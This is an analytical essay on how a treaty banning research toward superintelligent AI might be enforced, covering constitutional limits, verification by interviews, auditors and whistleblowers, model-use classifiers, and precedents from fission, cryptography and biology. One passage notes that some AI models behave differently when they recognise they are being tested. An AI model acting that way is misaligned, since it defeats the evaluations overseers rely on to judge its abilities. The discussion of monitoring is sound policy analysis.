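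Two justices in the Pentagon Papers case required the harm from publication to be direct and immediate, and the researcher's lawyer would reply that this harm is neither. To produce ASI, someone would have to combine a method that halves training costs with other discoveries and a great deal of computation, and experts disagree about whether the result would be dangerous. The government would also have to explain why its limits on chips and training runs were not enough, since courts ask whether a measure that restricts less speech would work. Research has not settled whether chip limits already slow algorithmic progress, and the researcher could use that uncertainty in her defence.

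She could also point to the scale of the ban. Warren blocked part of one article, while MIRI's proposal would give officials lasting control over much of a scientific field. The phrase "materially advance toward ASI" gives officials so much discretion that a court could easily object to it for the reasons the panel gave in *Bernstein*.

Her side has the better argument against a ban as broad as the one MIRI's commentary describes. A narrow ban on a few named techniques, with quick court review, would have a real chance of surviving, but only if the government had strong evidence that those techniques were dangerous. The legal and political outcomes therefore both depend on how convincing the evidence of danger is. If Congress and most experts came to share MIRI's fears, judges would probably take the danger more seriously too.

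A government could avoid some of these problems by punishing authors after publication, which is the only approach Article IX mentions. This would not be a prior restraint, but a court would still strictly scrutinize a law that punishes speech for its content. Punishment would also come too late to contain the published method. A ban on the experiments themselves would be easier to defend, because running a computer is conduct as well as speech, and governments already regulate dangerous experiments in other fields. But some advances in algorithms begin as mathematics, before there is any experiment to ban.

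### Conditions on funding

Researchers have no constitutional right to government grants. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the government may pay for some activities and not others, even when the choice affects what people say. An agency could therefore stop funding capabilities research if its statute allowed that, and a First Amendment challenge would be weak. It could also move sensitive work into classified programmes, where people often agree to show their writing to the government before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer.

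The government's power to attach conditions to funding has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make groups adopt its views as a condition of receiving money, because this controlled their speech outside the programme. An agency funding a university's cancer research could probably not require it to withhold AI work that someone else paid for. Even within a funded project, a right to veto publication may go too far. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal trial court struck down a contract clause that required researchers on an artificial heart project to get approval before publishing preliminary results.

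The larger weakness of funding conditions is practical, because companies do much of the leading AI research with their own money. Google employees, for example, led the work on the transformer. The conditions would influence universities most, although companies have the chips to make the best use of new methods. Scher and colleagues also mention paying researchers well to work on something else, and cite the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War. This raises few constitutional problems, but researchers would have to accept the offer.

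### China's technology export controls

China's government would face fewer legal obstacles, because Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for violating the constitution. Its ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 they added several AI technologies, including personalised recommendations, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok. The catalogue's rules apply to transfers abroad through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation, so they fit the sale of a recommendation algorithm better than the publication of a paper that anyone can download for free.

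The Export Control Law of 2020 is broader. It covers technical data for controlled items and treats giving that data to a foreigner as an export, much like the American deemed-export rule. Officials could also ban publication outright under the law on state secrets, which lists science and technology among the subjects they may classify.

China and the United States, the two essential members of MIRI's coalition, would therefore differ in their ability to enforce the ban. China could order an author to withdraw a preprint and keep the order secret, whereas an author in the United States could sue, and a judge might allow publication. China could then complain under Article XI that the United States had failed to prevent Banned Research, but the American government could not lawfully suppress the paper unless it won an appeal.

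## How compliance would be checked

Other governments would soon notice a banned paper, because anyone could read it. They would find it much harder to tell whether a country had stopped the research or had only stopped publishing it. The United States and China might each suspect that the other's best researchers had moved to a secret project.

Two parts of the November agreement deal with this problem. Article IX, paragraph 2, would have the CTB's Research Controls division develop ways to check on researchers and their employers. Article X covers national intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. In his August 2025 talk, Scher called verifying a research ban a "question mark" and one of the plan's weak points. His *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) lists 28 possible measures, some of which go beyond the agreement.

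### Interviews, job records and auditors

Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do research the agreement restricts, or who work in a related field. A former employee of an AI company might have to explain what her new start-up makes and why it needs someone with her skills. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may question the operators of nuclear sites.

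The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to protect her from misconduct by foreign officials, but she would probably say less about a secret government project with someone from that government listening. Scher suggests using lie detectors as an extra check. He concedes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the NSA require them for all their staff.

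The Research Controls division would also monitor where these researchers work. If a dozen specialists in training methods left their companies in the same month for vaguely described government jobs, other countries would want to know why. The treaty draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts", but the November text drops the whereabouts. This would be less intrusive for researchers but would give inspectors less information, since a job title does not show where people work or with whom.

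Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for monitoring employment. Governments founded it in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, so they would have less reason to sell their skills. The agreement would put many AI researchers out of work, and a similar programme for them might prevent more violations than checking job records would detect.

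Auditors would work full-time inside selected organisations, such as former AI developers and projects that are hard to tell apart from Restricted Research. Under the website's draft, the auditors would come from its international agency, while under the November agreement they would come from the United States and China. A company like OpenAI could therefore have Chinese auditors in its offices. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, but those inspectors work for the US government.

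In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher proposes several more measures for these organisations. AI programs could read all of the organisations' code and experiment logs and report only what is relevant to compliance, so that human inspectors would see fewer trade secrets. Companies could register research plans in advance. Several employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no restricted project existed, which would take little effort but would do little against a competent violator.

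Scher also proposes a review before publication, which Article VIII does not include. High-risk organisations and researchers would submit the results of Controlled Research to the authorities, who would check that none of it was banned. Classifiers, programs that sort texts by their content, could speed this up. Researchers in these fields who now develop code in public repositories would have to stop. Scher does not say how long a review could take.

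### Whistleblowers

Auditors can work only in organisations that inspectors know about. MIRI's proposals rely heavily on participants in secret projects to reveal them. Scher and colleagues argue that someone working on a hidden training run may also be afraid of ASI, and that the agreement should make it safer for them to speak up.

Article X would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, along with family members and close associates. States could not dismiss, threaten or prosecute them, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting. Members would offer them asylum and arrange safe travel. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear treaties have no such protections, so informants depend on the laws of the country they inform on. They add that states may need to amend the 1951 Refugee Convention, or supplement it, so that AI whistleblowers clearly qualify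 for asylum.

Rewards for informants might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects from their cases, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher calls this a direct model. But a government with a secret laboratory is unlikely to pay a fine, so someone else would have to fund the reward. In their commentary on the agreement, Scher and colleagues also worry that rewards would look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

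Article X seems to contradict itself on whistleblowers' identities. The CTB may disclose a name only when strictly necessary, but it must also give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, the second rule would require the CTB to pass a Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese project to the Chinese government. Anonymous reports, which the agreement allows, would reduce the danger, but if only a few people knew about the project, the details might identify the engineer. A final text would need an exception for whistleblowers.

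### National intelligence and challenge inspections

Article X leaves most of the search for secret projects to the members' own intelligence services. States would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring, in language that MIRI borrowed from Cold War arms treaties. No state would be obliged to spy, because MIRI assumes that fear of ASI would motivate states to do so anyway.

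Intelligence from member states has helped the IAEA, for instance with Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. Both programmes needed special materials and large plants. AI research needs relatively few chips, and Scher concedes it looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a project with many researchers and chips, though it might miss one inside a military facility.

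If a state had credible information about a suspicious site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for the inspection. In the meantime, other members could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the state that asked for the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. A country would face at most 20 inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

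MIRI modelled the inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, according to Scher, gives countries no right to refuse an inspection. But under MIRI's proposal the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The agreement would therefore be weakest against the two countries most able to build ASI. A veto would still look suspicious, and the other government could respond with its own sanctions or leave the agreement.

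No country has ever used the right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so there is no record to show how well such inspections would work for AI. Perhaps the threat deterred violations, or perhaps governments thought a request would be too politically damaging. Challenge inspections would suit data centres better than research groups. Nobody can move a data centre in a day, and its purpose is fairly obvious, but a few researchers with laptops look much the same whether or not their work is legal.

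### How many people inspectors would have to watch

MIRI's main reason for optimism is that few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues began with the contributors whom developers name in their announcements and technical reports:

- Google's Gemini 1.5: 1,135
- Meta's Llama 3: 559
- OpenAI's GPT-5: 470
- DeepSeek-V3: 199
- Alibaba's Qwen3: 177
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2: 168

The total is 2,708. Anthropic, xAI and some other companies don't publish comparable lists, so Scher and colleagues estimate that all top AI companies together have roughly 5,000 technical staff. In his talk three months earlier, Scher had estimated 1,000 or 2,000.

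They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant amount of computation to develop a frontier model. But this is one executive's opinion about who can manage a very expensive training run. It is weaker evidence about who might invent a better method, which can take far less computation.

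The agreement's broadest count includes everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI. About 4.8 million students have taken a popular machine learning course by Andrew Ng, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025.

Neither treaty draft matches its checks to these groups. The last column of this table is therefore a judgement about what would be practical:

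| Group | Estimated size | Checks that could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Repeated interviews, job records, national intelligence |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Auditors, yearly interviews, job records |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Job records, occasional interviews |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million | Auditors and checks on the companies themselves |
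| People with basic AI skills | Millions to tens of millions | Whistleblowers, ordinary police work |

To interview 5,000 people once a year, inspectors would need to do about 20 interviews every working day, which a modest agency could manage. Interviewing 70,000 people would take 280 a day, and ten million would take 40,000. The agreement's checks on individuals are therefore realistic for the staff of AI companies and perhaps for the wider research community, but not for everyone who could learn the subject.

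For chips, Scher and colleagues suggest watching companies instead of individuals. A small group of rogue engineers could hardly build its own chip factory, because the industry depends on so many specialised suppliers.

The law would also discourage many people. Scher guesses that once frontier research was illegal and stigmatized, total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Of 5,000 people, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 still at work. Some of those who continued despite the law might have a government's protection.

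Scher and colleagues admit that small projects are a problem. An attempt to develop an alternative to deep learning "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". The researchers might never have worked for an AI company, so nobody would interview them or monitor their jobs. They would not need a data centre visible to satellites. Inspectors would probably learn of the project only if a member reported it or published something. Scher thinks that academics and others with few resources would progress slowly, if at all, unless they found a new paradigm. MIRI wants research restrictions partly because such groups might find one, but its checks are weakest for this kind of research.

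### The Whitelist as evidence

The AI Technique Whitelist would let inspectors look for the results of hidden research as well as for the people doing it. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would read the code and check that every method in it was on the list. Scher and colleagues would treat a new method as evidence that restricted research had taken place.

A group could test ideas on a small secret cluster, but to get the full benefit of a discovery, it would want to use the largest data centres. Those would all be monitored, and inspectors would see the method in the code. Programs could do most of the reading, which would protect trade secrets. Even if inspections never caught anyone, they would make secret research less valuable by keeping its results off the largest machines. The Whitelist would name only methods that anyone may use, so it would not reveal which ideas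 governments considered dangerous.

An unlisted method would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove a violation. The developer might have found it by accident, or used an old technique that the CTB had never listed. Inspectors could not tell from the code who had invented the method or where. They would also miss research that used only secret chips or stayed below 10^22 FLOP, since developers would not have to submit runs that small.

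Better data, which Patel and Han credit with most of the recent progress in pretraining, would be harder to detect than better code. Researchers have proposed ways to verify which data a developer used to train a model, but Scher says these are not ready for use. Even if they were, inspectors would still have to decide whether the data counted as a prohibited improvement.

The CTB could also test the finished models. If a model performed much better than others trained with the same computation and approved methods, the cause might be something its developer hadn't reported. But nobody can yet predict a model's abilities precisely from what went into it, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Scher would therefore use surprising results only as a reason to investigate further.

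### AI systems that do AI research

The headcount argument assumes that people do the research, as Scher said in his talk. The November agreement relies on a judgement made in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously threaten that assumption. Since then, two leading developers have published measurements of how much their own researchers rely on AI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, claims that the company has built an "automated research intern". OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

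By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. An agent here is a model that works through a task on its own, for instance by writing and running code. Before June, agents had worked fewer total days than people. On these figures, counting only people would miss about three quarters of the hours worked.

It would not miss three quarters of the progress, however. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still choose the research questions and judge the results, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes. The success rates are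 also uncertain, because OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases.

Anthropic's figures are similarly mixed. News reports on a paper it published in June 2026 differ on how much of its code its Claude models write. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the share at 80%, while The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* puts it at more than 90%. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company wrote in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it believed the research was not yet twice as fast.

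These numbers are compatible. If writing code takes up half of a researcher's time, an AI that did all of it instantly would make the research only twice as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, the slowest step is now human code review.

Both companies are measuring their own products, and they have reasons to present them as useful and under control. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The review also cites earlier METR work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one in the report.

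METR's objection applies to the headcount argument too. If AI doubled each researcher's output, 75 people could do the work of 150, and inspectors would have to find a group half the size. In one scenario Anthropic has sketched, people keep control of the direction, but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At those ratios, between five and 50 people could match the 5,000 technical staff in MIRI's estimate. The scenario is hypothetical, and Anthropic's own figure of less than double is far below those ratios.

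On this evidence, counting people still works as a check, though less well than it did in August 2025. Skilled researchers remain necessary, so inspectors would still learn something from interviews and job records. But the agreement would let people keep using existing models, and the models of late 2026 can do days of research work under direction. MIRI's judgement that using existing models posed no obvious problem therefore needs revising.

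### Monitoring what people use models for

As AI takes over more of the research, inspectors would learn less from where researchers work and more from what people ask models to do. A project now needs both experts and chips. Scher writes that once models are good enough at AI research, a project will need only chips.

Inspectors would learn little from the total activity of those chips. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips it allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI had no reason to hide this shift, but an inspector who saw only the total would have missed it.

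Inspectors would therefore need to know what the models were doing. Scher suggests running classifiers on all of a model's inputs and outputs to flag restricted research. Many AI companies already do this for other prohibited uses, such as making biological weapons. Adding AI research would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the classifiers covered every conversation would be much harder. The classifiers would also have to distinguish banned research from ordinary programming, which is difficult when nobody has settled which research the ban covers.

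Another possibility is to let chips run only models that cannot do restricted research. Developers would have to show that a model lacked the ability, and no current test can establish that. The scheme would also require proof of which model each chip was running. The closest precedent is the software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher says has a poor record.

For new models, Scher mentions limiting code to 5% of the training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. Such models would probably be worse at all programming, so the public would lose one of the main uses of AI. The rule would also not apply to capable models that already exist.

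Closely monitoring AI models raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people, because AI systems have no recognised right to privacy. However, a classifier that reads a model's conversations also reads what its users wrote.

Inspectors could apply these measures only to chips they knew about. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and anyone can copy a model, so hidden data centres would become more dangerous as models improved. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of even eight H100s, and the agreement would deliberately leave clusters of up to 16 unmonitored.

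## What past limits on research achieved

Governments and scientists have tried to hold back dangerous findings before, with far fewer tools than MIRI's inspectors would have. The November agreement supports its research ban by citing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, export controls on encryption, and the safety guidelines that biologists agreed on at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a plan, not that it will work. They say little about how well these earlier restrictions worked.

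### The fission papers

In 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. He feared from the start that it could lead to a bomb. When he learned in January 1939 that German chemists had split uranium, he tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

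Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the plan that Szilard and his friends proposed. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the idea, but he later agreed to go along with the majority. Leading British physicists also supported the plan. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused because they doubted that every laboratory would keep to such a pact and feared losing funding for nuclear power research if others published first. A mistaken press release had also led them to think Americans had already announced the key result. In April 1939, *Nature* published the team's estimate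 that each fission releases three or four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had more success a year later. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Breit proposed a censorship committee in April 1940, and by the summer it controlled all American publication on fission. Journal editors sent Breit papers before printing them, and his committee released the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Participation was voluntary. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, which would protect the authors' claims to their discoveries. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, wrote that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that scientists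 were now "essentially on a war basis".

Even before the committee existed, Fermi had reluctantly withheld his and Herbert Anderson's measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Carbon absorbs so few that a reactor can use graphite, a form of carbon, to slow neutrons. German physicists got this measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker is more doubtful, arguing that German officials knew purer graphite might work but judged it too expensive.

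MIRI looked into Szilard's efforts to keep nuclear research secret long before it proposed a research ban. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Katja Grace concluded that he probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation. But this may have mattered little, because the project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

The censorship also had gaps. On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper on making neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Yet Soviet physicists overlooked the paper for three years, until their spies told them about plutonium (Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022).

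Official secrecy replaced voluntary censorship once the government committed to building a bomb. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it appeared once a month instead of twice. In March 1946 its editor, John Tate, consulted colleagues about releasing the plutonium papers he had held since 1941. In a letter reproduced by APS News (2024), the physicist Edward Condon agreed that more delay would harm research, but wanted to check in every possible way before the papers were released because of "spy scare hysteria". The papers appeared in 1946.

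### Nuclear secrecy under the government

Ord reports an estimate that the Manhattan Project employed between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists. Only a few of them spied for the Soviet Union, but Soviet intelligence obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages on the atomic bomb. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Ord infers that key ideas would leak within two months to two years of a breakthrough, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory.

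The secrecy itself revealed information. Soviet scientists worked out that the United States must be building a bomb when the names of prominent American physicists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the US government published an official history of the project. The second edition left out a sentence about reactor poisoning, a process that can shut a reactor down. Soviet readers compared the editions line by line and learned from the omission that the problem was important. Once the United States had bombed Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, which had been one of the most valuable secrets.

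After the war, former Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against lasting restrictions on their field. Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a fierce debate over whether nuclear research could remain free. Congress nevertheless made secrecy permanent in 1946, and the law still restricts weapons data. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them.

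It is hard to say how much of this is due to secrecy, because a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Separating uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while all of its scientific work took 8%. A country with a complete design still could not build a bomb without an enrichment plant or reactor.

Better methods gradually weakened that barrier. During the war, engineers in three countries gave up on enriching uranium with centrifuges. Small American and Soviet teams made them work afterwards, and Ord writes that they were about 50 times more efficient than other approaches. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch company, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. MIRI fears that efficient training methods will spread in the same way.

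### Reviewing cryptography papers

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had almost no competition from American academics. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, but it had no control over researchers who had found it on their own.

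In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a British government cryptographer, devised essentially the same encryption scheme that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented independently in 1977. The British government said nothing about his work in public until 1997. As far as anyone knows, the secret never leaked, but secrecy still kept the method from the public for only about four years.

The NSA first tried to influence researchers through their grants. Its director wrote to the National Science Foundation in 1980 about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the NSA had decided that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. The agency suggested that both men contact it about funding instead. The dispute reached the front page of *The New York Times*, and the foundation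 eventually funded Adleman's work itself.

A group of academics and officials then negotiated a compromise. From 1981, authors could send cryptography manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold a paper. Authors were free to refuse. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, regarded this as the end of mathematicians' freedom from government restraint. But the review restrained them very little. Most researchers went on publishing as before, and the arrangement faded during the 1980s.

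In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by its employee Ralph Merkle. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on an internet discussion group. The government did not prosecute him. Other forms of review lasted longer. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists NSA checks on material for open scientific meetings and review clauses in research contracts among the causes of conflict with academics.

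US export rules led American companies to sell weaker encryption abroad, which delayed the use of strong encryption in products. But the rules did not stop academics from developing better methods, and in 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues overstate what the rules achieved when they write that the government used them until 1996 to prevent the broader development and use of cryptography by private companies.

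### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some worried about creating new pathogens by accident, for instance by putting genes from a tumour virus into common gut bacteria. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar the following February and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The rules still prohibited some work, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

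The rules covered experiments, and biologists remained free to publish. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned them into conditions for its grants, which gave most American academics a strong reason to obey. Companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 a team in San Francisco that was racing to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they had destroyed the result, and they repeated the work with an approved carrier.

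The NIH began to relax the rules within three years, because experiments had shown no sign of the feared dangers and companies wanted to make drugs with the technique. Asilomar therefore succeeded by its own standard, since scientists paused, found most of the work safe and resumed it with precautions. MIRI could hardly allow the same approach for ASI, because it believes the experiment that would settle whether ASI is dangerous would kill everyone.

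Asilomar also shows that voluntary rules can miss secret research. While Western biologists were debating safety, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a covert biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and used genetic engineering. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but the treaty did not provide for inspections.

### The bird flu papers

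H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both had NIH funding, and they sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

In December 2011, a US government advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this, and neither did the NIH, because the research was unclassified. A presidential directive from 1985 makes classification the government's normal way of restricting the results of basic research it funds. In January, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to a year.

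The plan to remove the details soon failed. Health officials in countries with infected birds had good reason to see the mutations, but nobody had a workable way to share the full papers with only some people. Many scientists had also already seen the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta. After reading revised versions in March 2012, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence and then granted it. Both papers were in print by late June, about six months after the board's first recommendation.

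Since then, American policy has focused on which experiments to fund. The government paused funding for some research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses from 2014 to 2017, and then required special review of proposals. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more infectious or harmful, until a new policy was in place. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. None of these measures lets officials forbid privately funded scientists to publish.

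### MIRI's own secrecy

MIRI has limited its own publications. In November 2018, Nate Soares announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone specifically decided to release them. He worried that a better understanding of AI might also help people build more capable systems. He hoped that researchers would think more freely without having to consider whether each idea was safe to publish, and that they would save time by not explaining unfinished work to outsiders.

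In MIRI's update at the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the research had largely failed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. Soares didn't attribute the failure to secrecy, and the problem may have been too hard. MIRI published much more of its thinking over the next year.

No major leak is known, so a small group that believes in the reasons for secrecy can apparently keep quiet for a few years. But outsiders cannot tell whether MIRI withheld anything that would have advanced AI, or whether criticism from other researchers would have exposed the problems sooner. MIRI's November agreement would create similar uncertainty on a much larger scale, since few people could check whether officials were banning the right research.

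### Five features compared

The cases differ in ways that plausibly affected how well each restriction worked. The entries in this table are rough judgements:

| Research | People involved | Commercial value | Rare materials | Agreement among scientists | Already known elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1940 | Dozens | Distant | Uranium, huge plants | High in wartime | Partly |
| Cryptography, 1980s | Hundreds | Growing | None | Low | Often |
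| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Hundreds | Small, then large | None | High for a short pause | Basic technique |
| H5N1 transmission | Dozens | Low | Virus samples, secure labs | Divided | Partly |
| MIRI's research | About a dozen | None intended | None | High inside MIRI | Unknown |
| AI capabilities | 5,000 to 70,000 | Very high | Many chips for large training runs | Divided | Often |

The small number of physicists helped Breit, and so did the *Physical Review*. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office there, so a handful of editors could stop publication. AI researchers can put papers online themselves. MIRI counts 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies, no more than the number of scientists on the Manhattan Project, so secrecy on that scale is possible. But the Manhattan Project had wartime powers and guarded sites, and spies still leaked its main designs.

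Commercial value has usually worked against restrictions. Joliot's team wanted to develop nuclear power, banks needed encryption, and drug companies lobbied for looser rules on DNA research. AI companies have more money at stake than any of these groups did. They also have commercial reasons to keep some methods secret from rivals, and a government could build on those reasons to restrict publication. But the companies would resist a ban on using the methods.

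AI is most like nuclear technology in that training the largest models requires specialised hardware. But discovering a method can take very little hardware, as it did with the transformer, so in this respect capabilities research is more like cryptography. Chip limits might stop someone from using an idea at full scale, just as a shortage of uranium could stop someone with a bomb design, but they would not stop the idea from spreading.

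Lawrence's letter shows that agreement among scientists can change quickly, though his own view changed only after Germany conquered France. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people, including leading AI researchers, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That is wider public agreement about the danger than physicists had in 1939. But the statement did not include a request to stop publishing, and many signatories have continued to build more capable systems.

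Secrecy achieves little when others already have the finding or will soon reach it. Several AI companies in the United States and China work on similar problems with similar tools, so an idea one withholds may occur to another within months. Much earlier work is also public. Physicists in 1940 faced the same difficulty because the discovery of fission had already been published, but they could still withhold measurements that took skill and good equipment to repeat.

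### The optimistic and the sceptical reading

A supporter of MIRI's proposals could answer that most of these failures had causes the agreement would remove. Joliot refused partly because he expected others to publish, whereas a treaty with inspections would bind all the leading countries. The NSA's review was voluntary and covered only Americans. Soviet spies stole nuclear designs because their government was racing to build a bomb, and under MIRI's agreement the major powers would have promised not to race. Imperfect secrecy can also be useful. Withholding Fermi's one measurement may have helped misdirect the German programme, and a few years' delay could matter if alignment researchers used the time well.

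A sceptic would reply that the physicists' secrecy in 1940 protected a lead, since they kept results from Germany while the United States and Britain went on to build the bomb. MIRI instead wants every country, including the leaders, to give up the technology. Only the pauses in DNA and bird flu research were meant to cover all scientists, and neither lasted much more than a year.

MIRI's standard for success is also much higher than that of nuclear policy, because in its view a single ASI anywhere would be fatal. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, generally gets credit for keeping down the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the weapons anyway.

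The record gives more support to sceptics of MIRI's proposals where they would restrict a broad field for decades. Of the restrictions covered here, only nuclear secrecy lasted that long, and the need for scarce materials and enormous plants helped sustain it. The case for optimism is stronger for a narrow limit on a few results that are hard to reproduce, especially if governments control the hardware needed to exploit them. Even then, the record suggests a delay of months or a few years, much of which would depend on rivals not finding the same results themselves.

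## How far a publication limit would slow the spread of methods

How long a withheld method stays with its inventors depends on how it could reach other laboratories. Researchers there can read about it in a paper, find it in released code or weights, learn it from a colleague who has changed jobs, or think of it themselves. A publication limit would stop papers and released code in the countries that apply it. MIRI needs the wider ban on the research itself to stop methods from spreading through job changes or rediscovery.

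### Four routes between laboratories

A paper usually contains the idea, evidence that it works and enough detail to reproduce it. Released code saves other developers much of the engineering. Released weights reveal less about training, but they do reveal the model's design, because anyone who runs them has to know how the parts of the network fit together. They also give other developers a strong model to start from.

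A researcher who joins a rival brings knowledge that papers often leave out, such as which experiments failed. This is why Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, consider methods far harder to contain than weights. A company can guard its weights in one place, but knowledge of its methods is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

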